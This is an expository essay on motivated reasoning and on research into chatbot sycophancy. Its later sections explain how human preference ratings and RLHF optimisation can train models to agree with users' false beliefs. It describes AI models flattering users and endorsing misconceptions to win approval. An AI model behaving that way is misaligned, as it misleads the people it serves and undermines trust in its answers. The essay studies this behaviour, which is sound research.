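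Kahan gives a stronger reply in *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)*. Under Bayes' rule, people multiply their prior odds by the weight of the new evidence, but the rule doesn't specify how to decide that weight. Kahan argues that someone who wants accurate beliefs should weigh evidence by standards that don't depend on what she already thinks. If she weighs it entirely by whether it agrees with her, no evidence can change her mind. If she does so only partly, she will still learn, but more slowly than she should.

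This is a good objection to calling the sceptics reasonable. It doesn't show that they are motivated, since a person can let her existing beliefs affect her judgement too much without wanting them to be true. Kahan accepts the distinction. He uses "confirmation bias" for cases where existing beliefs determine how much weight a person gives evidence, and "politically motivated reasoning" for cases where loyalty to a group does.

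To detect whether people adjust what they see to suit their political side, Kahan would show everyone the same evidence and change only its political meaning. Viewers might watch the same film of a protest after hearing either that the protesters oppose abortion or that they oppose the army. If conservatives see violence only when the protesters are said to oppose the army, and liberals only when they are said to oppose abortion, both groups are making this adjustment.

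But an unmotivated viewer could do that too. Someone who sincerely thinks anti-abortion protesters are peaceful has a reason to interpret an ambiguous shove as an accident. Besides changing what the evidence means for her group, the label gives her information about who is in the film.

### Why the Bayesian account fits any result

The Bayesian account has an equally serious weakness. Bayes' rule puts no limits on a person's prior beliefs, or on how likely she thinks a piece of evidence would be if a claim were true or false. In Coppock's example, someone sees footage of a Moon rocket taking off and becomes more convinced that NASA faked the landings, because she thinks NASA would broadcast such footage to sell the lie. With the right starting assumptions, she is following Bayes' rule. A Bayesian could therefore explain any effect of a correction afterwards, whether belief went up, went down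 or stayed the same.

Coppock considers making the theory testable by assuming that people never think evidence for a claim is more likely to appear if the claim is false than if it is true. This assumption rules out the listener whose belief rose to 0.85, so a clear case of backfire would refute the restricted theory. The rarity of backfire is consistent with that theory but doesn't prove that people follow Bayes' rule, since theories of motivated reasoning don't require backfire either.

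In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, the political scientist Andrew Little models people whose wishes affect their beliefs. In his model, each of these people has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person without such wishes who would hold the same beliefs after any message.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a wish multiplies a person's odds in the same way that evidence does:

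new odds = prior odds × weight of the evidence × pull of the wish

Two women might both put the odds that a claim is true at 2 to 1 for different reasons. Her reading alone would put the first woman at 1 to 1, but she wants the claim to be true, and this doubles her odds. The second has no such wish but has read more in the claim's favour. New evidence that halves the odds takes both women to 1 to 1, and evidence that triples the odds takes both to 6 to 1, so no sequence of messages will make them answer differently.

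An unmotivated person might give the same answer as a motivated one, so researchers can't detect motives just by comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to the same facts. Bayesians can't rule out a motive by showing that this is possible, either.

### Experiments that can separate them

One way to avoid this problem is to send a message that the listener thinks is equally likely to be true or false, because a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source from it. Thaler (2020) did this in *The Fake News Effect*.

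About 1,000 Americans answered numerical questions on subjects such as crime under Obama and racial discrimination by employers. For each question, they gave a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their number. The message came from either True News, a source that was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants judged how likely it was that True News had sent it.

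Participants had just said that "higher" and "lower" were equally likely, so neither message should have affected their judgement of the source. But they thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't, with a margin of error of about 1 point. Thaler found the effect again a year later with new participants. Trust in messages on neutral questions fell between trust in those that suited the participants' party and trust in those that didn't.

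Participants also changed their beliefs, and they were more likely to revise their answers away from the average answer than towards it. This is good evidence that people's wishes affect both their ratings and their beliefs. It doesn't show that corrections usually backfire, because Thaler deliberately removed the information that a real correction contains. Fake News was also always wrong, unlike most real news outlets, so anyone who suspected that it had sent a message had good reason to believe the opposite.

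Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test with more realistic information. They used the fact that a Bayesian reaches the same belief whatever order the evidence comes in. But if a wish affects how someone reads evidence, it should matter whether she has the wish before she reads it.

In their first study, Americans read about real ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They read reasons for or against a proposal and learned, either before or after reading those reasons, which party's politicians backed it. Participants found reasons more persuasive when they fitted their own earlier view or their party's position. But learning the party's position first made no more difference to their final opinion than learning it last.

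In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than people arguing against. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing which side they would defend had apparently affected how people read the evidence.

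The first study offers the clearest experimental support for Coppock's point, since the ratings were biased but there was no sign of the motive that was supposed to explain the bias. It may have been too weak a test, though, because proposals with support in both parties give people little reason to defend their side, whereas Thaler asked about some of the most divisive subjects in American politics. The second study suggests that arguing is what triggers such motives, which fits the suspicion that writing out objections hardened people's views in the older experiments.

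If motivated reasoning works by finding clever excuses, better thinkers should be more biased. *Bayesian or biased?* found instead that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to what an unbiased Bayesian would believe. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) found that cognitive ability generally helped people judge news correctly, even when the news contradicted their views, but made motivated judgements stronger on some topics.

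### The unpleasantness of disagreement

Both accounts so far could hold even if the listener felt nothing. But people often find it unpleasant to hear opposing views, and a low rating may simply reflect that feeling.

Coppock imagines a progressive whose uncle spends Thanksgiving dinner arguing for a wall on the Mexican border. Afterwards, her liking for him is 8 out of 100, when it would have been 90 without the argument. Her support for other border security spending is 25, when it would have been 20. He has made her furious and also slightly persuaded her. Her support for the wall itself falls from 2 to 1, which Coppock attributes to her associating it with people she dislikes rather than to the uncle's facts.

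In a series of experiments on political arguments, Dorison (2019) found that disagreement made people more angry than anxious. Minson and Dorison review three possible reasons why opposing views are unpleasant. Two are that such views may threaten a person's sense of self or take effort to think about. The third, which has the most evidence behind it, is naive realism, the illusion that one sees the world objectively. People under this illusion tend to assume that those who disagree with them are ignorant or biased, which makes them annoying to listen to. The listener in the Bayesian example also thinks worse of a source because it contradicts her, so the annoyance and the loss of trust may have the same origin.

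People also avoid opposing views partly because they expect hearing them to feel worse than it does. *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts* (Dorison, Minson and Rogers, 2019) reports five studies with 2,455 people. Clinton voters overestimated how bad they would feel watching Trump's inaugural address, and supporters of both parties made the same mistake about speeches by the other party's senators, mainly because they underestimated how much they would agree with. When the researchers corrected these expectations, people's tendency to choose agreeable material fell by 24% to 34%.

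Learning that a speech would be less upsetting changed people's choices, which shouldn't have happened if they chose sources purely for accuracy, so the expected feeling seems to matter in its own right. However, someone who learns that the speech won't upset her may also conclude that it is more sensible than she thought, so the experiment doesn't completely separate feelings from judgements of accuracy. The wider evidence that people mispredict their feelings is also mixed, according to Patel and Urry's *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*.

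Stein and Meyersohn found that even readers who already doubted a claim were more suspicious of a journalist who corrected it. Bayes' rule predicts the opposite, since a reader who gives a claim only a 0.20 chance of being true should trust a source more for denying it. Disagreement can't explain these readers' suspicion, because the journalists agreed with them. This is a better reason to think that trust depends on more than accuracy.

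## What happens when a chatbot disagrees with its user

Chatbots make it easier to study people's ratings and their views together. A researcher can make the same AI model agree or argue with users by changing a few lines of instructions, then ask users what they think of the chatbot and of the subject. Most of these experiments find the same gap as the fact-checking ones. People like a chatbot less when it disagrees with them, but on average they still move towards its arguments. However, making an ordinary chatbot even more agreeable doesn't seem to make people like it more.

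### Arguing with a chatbot about gun control

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on American political disputes, with 3,285 people in all. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group's chatbot validated their view of gun control, and another's questioned it and suggested other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of it before and after the conversation.

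The validating chatbot was deliberately sycophantic. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when doing so is inaccurate or shows poor judgement.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, people whose chatbot argued with them ended up with attitudes 2.28 percentage points less extreme. Those whose chatbot agreed with them became 2.68 points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. If being contradicted strengthened people's views, the first group should have become more extreme too.

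People saw the disagreeable chatbot as highly biased and the sycophantic one as unbiased, and when they could choose, they consistently preferred the sycophantic one. The disagreeable chatbot was one-sided, because the researchers had told it to question whatever view the person held. But the sycophantic chatbot was also one-sided, in the other direction, and people apparently didn't notice.

The third experiment helps to explain why people's ratings of the chatbots didn't match the changes in their views. Its 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, and the researchers varied whether the chatbot agreed with them and whether it offered any facts. When both chatbots gave facts, the sycophantic one left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one did. When neither gave facts, there was no difference in extremity. The effect on attitudes therefore came mostly from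 the facts, while people's enjoyment of the conversation depended mainly on whether the chatbot validated them.

Attitudes to policies such as gun control and universal healthcare can become less extreme without becoming better informed. A chatbot that argues with everyone will also weaken views that people hold for good reasons.

### An assistant told to put accuracy first

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a chatbot closer to a useful product than one that argues with everyone. They instructed an "objective" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to judge claims on their merits, disagree when it had reason to, and stay respectful. They also told it to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good argument. They compared this version with the model's default behaviour and with two sycophantic versions, one mild and one strong.

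Naveed and Fain first ran all four versions through standard tests. In one, a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers to factual questions and pushing a wrong or alternative answer. The objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version. On ordinary questions without pressure, the four versions scored within about a point of one another.

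Then 200 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, each discussed three proposals with one of the versions. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Its average ratings were still between 3.6 and 3.8, above the midpoint, so people liked it less than the default but didn't dislike it.

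The table shows how each version behaved in the tests and what happened to people's opinions in the discussions.

| Version | Accepted the user's assumptions | Correct after repeated challenges | Opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 50% | 60% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
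| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Opinions changed about equally often with all four versions, but the direction of the changes may have differed. Three quarters of the changes after talking to the default version were away from neutral, compared with only about half for the objective version. If the objective version's objections had made people hold their opinions more strongly, its share should have been larger than the default version's. Naveed and Fain report these percentages without testing the difference between them. They did find that people who talked to the objective version moved further towards disagreeing with the proposals.

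The drops in confidence are harder to interpret. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of a drop were about five times as high with the objective version as with the default, but the margin of error runs from about two times to nearly fourteen. Drops were also more common with the strongly sycophantic version than with the default, even though the sycophantic version hardly ever disagreed with anyone. Average confidence rose overall, and the average change did not differ significantly between versions. A drop can also be a sensible response to hearing a good objection for the first time.

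The experiment doesn't show that the objective version improved anyone's opinions. None of the three proposals has a factually correct answer, and Naveed and Fain measured the model's accuracy on questions other than the ones people discussed. They also had no group that talked about something else, so they could compare the versions only with each other.

In a second study, 198 people wrote two complaint emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with about 9 for the default. The quality of the final emails, as graded by an AI, did not differ significantly. The tasks were fairly easy, so better criticism may not have been able to improve the emails much.

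### Disagreement or an unfriendly tone?

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as how often it agreed. The sycophantic versions were instructed to be warm and validating, while the objective version was instructed only to be respectful. People may have objected to its coolness rather than its disagreement. If so, a developer could fix the problem by making an accurate chatbot friendlier.

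Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, came closer to separating the two. They gave three chatbots the same instructions about tone and style. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's view, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one questioned the user's view and offered counter-arguments.

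In one of their studies, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

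This makes tone alone an unlikely explanation, although identical instructions don't guarantee an identical tone. It is harder to sound warm when telling someone she may be wrong about her sister than when telling her she is right. Also, 45% of people preferred a chatbot that didn't take their side.

In another of the studies, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it about half a standard deviation higher for emotional support and nearly three quarters of a standard deviation higher for making them feel valued. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.) But the two groups gave about equal ratings for practical advice and new perspectives. People can apparently distinguish a conversation's comfort from its information, at least when asked about each separately. A single question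 about the chatbot's overall quality would mix the two.

The preference also lasted. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Throughout, people with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt more understood than people with the other two. They were more certain of their views than people with the challenging chatbot, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one.

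Two other researchers, Hall and Hart, asked about learning as well as liking. In their study, described in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model in its default form. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies that explained their thinking more fully. Stanford (2026) reported research on personal advice in which users also preferred the agreeable model.

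Users don't always rate a chatbot lower for disagreeing with them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on technical problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot, and rated both equally highly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. The researchers think participants liked the pleasant tone of both. Some participants noticed slight differences but attributed them to things like formatting or the depth of the explanations.

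With only 24 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, it makes sense that disagreement would bother people less in a technical task. A novice told that she has misdiagnosed a faulty program has less reason to be upset than someone told that she has treated a friend badly. One participant marked a chatbot down as unreliable because the participant still doubted its diagnosis, so disliking and disbelieving a message can also go together.

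### Conspiracy theories and other firmly held views

A chatbot's corrections should be most likely to backfire on conspiracy theories, because many researchers thought evidence could barely weaken belief in them. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI model weakened participants' belief in a conspiracy theory that each participant had named. The effects in their two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is very large for a correction.

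Participants in these experiments first describe a theory they find convincing and say why. The AI model sums up the theory in a sentence, and participants rate from 0 to 100 how likely that sentence is to be true. The model then argues against the theory, responding to the reasons participants gave, and they rate the same sentence again.

The original participants had heard that they would be talking to a neutral AI, and the conversations were polite. Perhaps people accepted the corrections only because nothing about them felt like an attack. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The table shows how far belief fell in their first experiment, among 1,290 people who began at about 82 out of 100 on average. (It leaves out two groups in which only the measurement of belief changed, with much the same results.)

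| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original design | 10.9 |
| People knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI gave replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

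Only the last version was clearly weaker. The others may differ by smaller amounts, since the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. But people who thought they were in a debate had good reason to defend their views, and their belief still fell as much as anyone's. Removing the facts reduced the effect most, which fits what Rathje and colleagues found about attitudes.

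The second experiment, with 903 people, had a control group who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Their belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 points among people who discussed the theory. A single message from the AI, tailored to the person's reasons, lowered belief by 11.8 points even though the person could not reply.

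Costello and colleagues also checked whether the effect depended on trust in AI. Before the conversation, participants rated their trust in technologies like ChatGPT on a seven-point scale. Among 2,594 people from this experiment and the two in 2024, each extra point of trust went with about 2 more points of belief change. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the conversation still lowered belief by 10.7 points compared with the control group. Because participants rated AI in general, and did so before the conversation, the ratings don't show how they felt about the chatbot afterwards.

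*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* gives more direct evidence that distrust matters. People who were told before a conversation with ChatGPT that it might be politically biased were less persuaded by it, which fits the Bayesian account of biased sources. If people come to see a chatbot as biased because it disagrees with them, it may persuade them less the next time, even if it persuaded them the first time.

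Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary political disputes in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In two experiments, one on immigration and one on how schools handle controversial topics, about 3,700 Americans read or discussed arguments that GPT-4 had written against their position. (People without a clear position got arguments for one side or the other.) Control groups read or chatted about board games. On average, the arguments moved attitudes 2.5 to 4 percentage points in the intended direction. Attitudes didn't detectably move in only one case, when GPT-4 asked some people in the immigration experiment about their own experience instead of giving them arguments.

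People moved towards the other side's position without thinking much better of the other side. None of the approaches made participants significantly more willing to see their opponents on immigration as reasonable or worthy of respect, and only the two kinds of live conversation did so on schools. Argyle and colleagues suggest the result on schools may be because tolerance of different views was one of GPT-4's main arguments on that issue.

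### Did anyone move the wrong way?

As in the correction experiments, an average shift towards the chatbot's argument could still conceal some people who backfired.

Argyle and colleagues report that individual attitudes shifted by anything from 1 point away from the argument to 1.33 points towards it, on a measure where the largest possible shift was 2 points. The largest shift away was far bigger than the average effect of 0.05 to 0.08 points. But the range covers both people who had argued with GPT-4 and people who had chatted about board games, so it can't show whether the argument backfired on anyone.

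In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 23% of those who began by thinking their theory more likely true than false ended up thinking it more likely false, compared with 1.5% in the control group. In the first experiment, the researchers asked everyone whose belief had stayed the same or risen why the AI hadn't persuaded them. Some of their categories for the answers cover complaints about bias or shallow arguments. But the answers can't show how common backfire was, because they combine people whose belief hadn't changed with people whose belief had risen.

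The best reason to think backfire was uncommon is that average belief fell even among the people most likely to resist. In the second experiment, the conversation lowered belief, relative to the control group, by 9.8 points among people who said their theory was very important to how they saw the world and by 14.7 points among everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Belief also fell by about 7 points among people who said that most of those close to them shared it. People who had found earlier counter-arguments weak responded less.

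### Advice from a chatbot that mostly agrees

Few people ask a chatbot to argue with them. They ask for advice, and an ordinary chatbot usually supports what they were already thinking. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether such advice pushes people further towards what they already favour.

The 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions, chosen at random from a set of 30. They might decide how much of $3 to send to a stranger, forecast a company's earnings or choose how much money to put into an investment fund. For each decision, a participant first said which way she was leaning. She then decided either without help or after talking for about three minutes with one of two chatbots. One behaved much like ChatGPT, and the other was also instructed to help her feel confident in her leaning and her reasons for it.

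The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the person's leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks. If people had taken this at face value, those leaning towards a high number should have gone higher and those leaning towards a low number lower. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this as the change in the gap between the two groups, in standard deviations:

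effect on the gap = change among people leaning high − change among people leaning low

effect on the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

Both groups moved towards the middle. Without a chatbot, their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot's advice closed roughly a fifth of that gap. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, about the price people would pay for coffee, showed even marginally significant evidence of a wider gap.

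Conlon and Schwardmann had also described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the result on the assumption that the chatbot was sycophantic. Most of them (82%) expected the gap to widen. The survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy first, which may have encouraged that answer.

A chatbot can take a person's side and still tell her things she hadn't considered. More than a third of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the person's leaning, and it also offered facts. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery from a chatbot and allow for it. In support, they found that choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. But these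 analyses were exploratory, and regular users may differ from others in ways unrelated to their experience of flattery.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, however, 77% of the considerations supported the person's leaning, and the gap shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no change. The extra agreement removed most of the benefit of the advice, but it didn't drive people further apart than if they had decided alone.

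This result is closer than it seems to that of Rathje and colleagues, whose sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme. In their first gun-control experiment, GPT-4o without special instructions didn't significantly increase extremity either. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe the specially instructed chatbots in that research as only "sometimes" shifting attitudes, which is more cautious than Rathje and colleagues' own abstract.

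The topics also differed. Someone who has just learned the rules of an economic game leans only slightly toward one view and has no friends who share it, so a few facts may be enough to change her mind. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy might do more to confirm people's views on topics tied to their identity, such as politics.

### How much agreement people want

After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 for usefulness and enjoyment. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, knowing that this choice would take effect for a few of them. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. About 65% were willing to use the same chatbot again, and extra sycophancy reduced this by 1.5 percentage points, a marginally significant drop.

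These differences are too small for most users to notice. They are some evidence that people dislike flattery, but better evidence that people don't want more of it than chatbots already give them. The choice of model affected both ratings about three times as much. People rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points and more enjoyable by 0.12 points.

Naveed and Fain's participants rated the default chatbot higher on respect than the objective version, by about a fifth of the length of the scale. Their ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the default and either sycophantic version. Similarly, in Hall and Hart's experiment, people responded in much the same way to the default chatbot and the one instructed to validate people.

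An ordinary chatbot may therefore already be about as agreeable as most people want, which would make sense if developers adjust their models to users' ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance neither grew nor shrank significantly across models released since 2024.

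In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, most people chose the sycophantic chatbot over the neutral one, but that doesn't necessarily contradict this. The neutral chatbot had instructions not to agree or disagree with anyone, so it was probably less agreeable than the products people are used to. People were also discussing personal problems, and feeling understood may have been much of what they wanted. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were more eager to talk to a chatbot about tasks with a correct answer than about other tasks, which suggests they mostly wanted help getting the answer right.

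People fairly consistently dislike it when a chatbot challenges their politics or personal decisions. This dislike appears in both their ratings and their choices, with models from several companies, and lasts for at least three weeks. There is much less evidence that people mind being contradicted about a technical problem. A company that tested its current chatbot only against a more flattering one would probably find that users hardly cared about the difference, and would miss the much larger drop in ratings that would come from making the chatbot more willing to disagree.

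## How low ratings for disagreement train a model to agree

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and says she thinks it does. It doesn't. During training, the model might write two replies, one agreeing with her and one correcting her, and a rater would pick the one they think is better. If raters tend to pick the reply that agrees, the model becomes more likely to agree with other users who are wrong, and this tendency can become strong even if the raters' preference was slight.

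### Turning choices into rewards

Researchers call the usual form of approval training reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the developer first fine-tunes a model that has already learned from a large body of text on example conversations, before anyone rates anything. The later training for high rewards keeps the chatbot close to this fine-tuned version.

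A rater says only which response is better, so the developer needs a way to turn choices into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that raters' choices depend on the difference between the two responses' rewards:

share choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If the rewards are equal, raters split evenly. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in reward that would explain any other split:

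reward of A − reward of B = ln(share choosing A ÷ share choosing B)

Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply over an equally good correction 60% of the time. The reward gap is the average reward for replies that agree minus the average for replies that correct. Here it is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

### How a slight preference grows

A model that copied these raters would agree 60% of the time. But the last stage of training looks for high rewards instead of copying the raters' choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of it, in which the developer finds the model with the highest value of:

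average reward − (distance from the starting model ÷ β)

The starting model is the fine-tuned chatbot. The distance, which specialists call KL divergence, measures how much the probabilities of its responses have changed. The optimisation strength, β, sets how far the model will move for a given gain in reward. The best model under this rule gives each response a new probability:

new probability = starting probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

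Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two possible replies, it cancels out of the odds of agreeing:

new odds = starting odds × e^(β × reward gap)

If the model in the illustration agreed half the time at the start, its odds were 1 to 1. At strength 5 they become 1.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 7.6 to 1, so the model now agrees about 88% of the time. The table shows the same sum for other strengths and starting points. (The strength has no natural unit, so 5 is only an example.)

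| Optimisation strength | Agreement if the model started at 50% | If it started at 10% | If it started at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 69% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 88% | 46% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 87% | 37% |

A real model can word its agreement in countless ways, and each wording gets its own reward. For this general case, Shapira and colleagues prove that:

change in agreement = covariance of agreement and e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

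The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore grows if, among the starting model's own responses, the ones that agree tend to have a higher exponentiated reward, e^(β × reward). When optimisation is weak, the rule becomes simpler. If p is the share of responses that agreed at the start, then:

change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

So weak optimisation increases agreement when the reward gap is positive and reduces it when the gap is negative. The change is also small if the model almost never agreed with the false claim before optimisation, because p is then close to zero.

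Strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the shift, because the exponential gives the highest rewards much more weight. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example. To put numbers on it, suppose every agreeing reply has a reward of 1, while nine corrections in ten have a reward of 0 and the tenth, which is brilliant, has a reward of 5. Corrections average 0.5, so the gap in average reward favours agreement. If the model starts out equally likely to agree or correct, agreement rises to about 51% at strength 0.1 but falls to about 15% at strength 1, because the model has learned to give the brilliant correction.

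The gap can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average reward is about 0.09 lower than the reward for correcting, because the Bradley-Terry formula assigns a very low reward to a reply that loses 99% of the time.

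### When credit for accuracy cancels the gap

The illustration assumed that the correction and the agreeing reply were equally good. When the user is wrong, the correction is usually more accurate, and raters may give it credit for that. Suppose raters still have the same taste for agreement but also prefer the more accurate of two equally agreeable replies. In the Bradley-Terry model, the two preferences add up, with opposite signs.

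| How often raters choose the more accurate of two equally agreeable replies | Reward gap | Agreement after training at strength 5, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.41 | 88% |
| 55% | +0.20 | 74% |
| 60% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | −0.44 | 10% |

The raters dislike correction equally in every row. When they care about accuracy as much as agreement, training does not change the model's tendency to agree. If they care somewhat more about accuracy than agreement, the same procedure that made the model sycophantic trains it to correct people.

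This only works if raters can tell which reply is accurate. Most people could look up whether muscle turns into fat, but they may not know which of two accounts of a tax law is right. Accuracy then has little or no effect on their ratings, but they still favor agreement as much as before.

### What the reward leaves out

A reward model gives two replies the same reward if they lose equally often to the same more agreeable alternative, even if only one of them taught the user anything. Suppose the first reply correctly tells a user that muscle can't turn into fat. She finds it condescending, but it leaves her 40% confident in her old belief instead of 60%. The second wrongly tells another user that lifting weights has no effect on muscle, and he notices the mistake and ignores the reply.

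The data can't be used to distinguish the two cases. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe it, a typical preference dataset records the prompt, the responses and which one the rater preferred, often with the time and occasionally with an identifier for the rater. It doesn't include the rater's beliefs, so it shows which response the rater approved of but not whether any response changed the rater's mind.

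The fact-check of Donald Trump's crime claims persuaded his supporters but made them rate the article as less fair. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would have taught it to leave the fact-check out.

*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) gives much the same explanation for sycophancy, though only as a candidate mechanism. It suggests that one reward mixes people's dissatisfaction with incorrect content and their dissatisfaction with social discomfort. The mixing need not be complete, since raters who mark down errors more than bluntness will produce a reward that mostly tracks errors. But a developer who sees only the reward can't tell which kind of dissatisfaction lowered it.

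The developer can't just discard low ratings either. OpenAI, which collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users, says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### What raters' choices reward

The best-known evidence that human choices favour agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public set of human choices that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then tested how well these features predicted the raters' choices.

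Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so raters favored agreement only slightly. That slight preference still matters because training can amplify it.

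Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 common misconceptions and compared a reply that convincingly agreed with each one against replies that corrected it. The reward model scored the agreeing reply higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

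Much of the 95% figure may reflect a preference for full, persuasive writing. The bare corrections gave no details, while the agreeing replies were the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another of Anthropic's reward models. In the fairer comparison, with explained corrections, the accurate replies mostly scored higher.

Training on these rewards had mixed effects. As Anthropic trained Claude 2, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to what users said they liked, and to repeat their mistakes about who had written a poem. Yet when the researchers had another model write up to 32 replies and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage of training.

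Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap more directly, using questions from the same 2023 research in which a user suggests an answer or challenges one the model has given. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and three public reward models scored the replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the correcting replies did on the rest.

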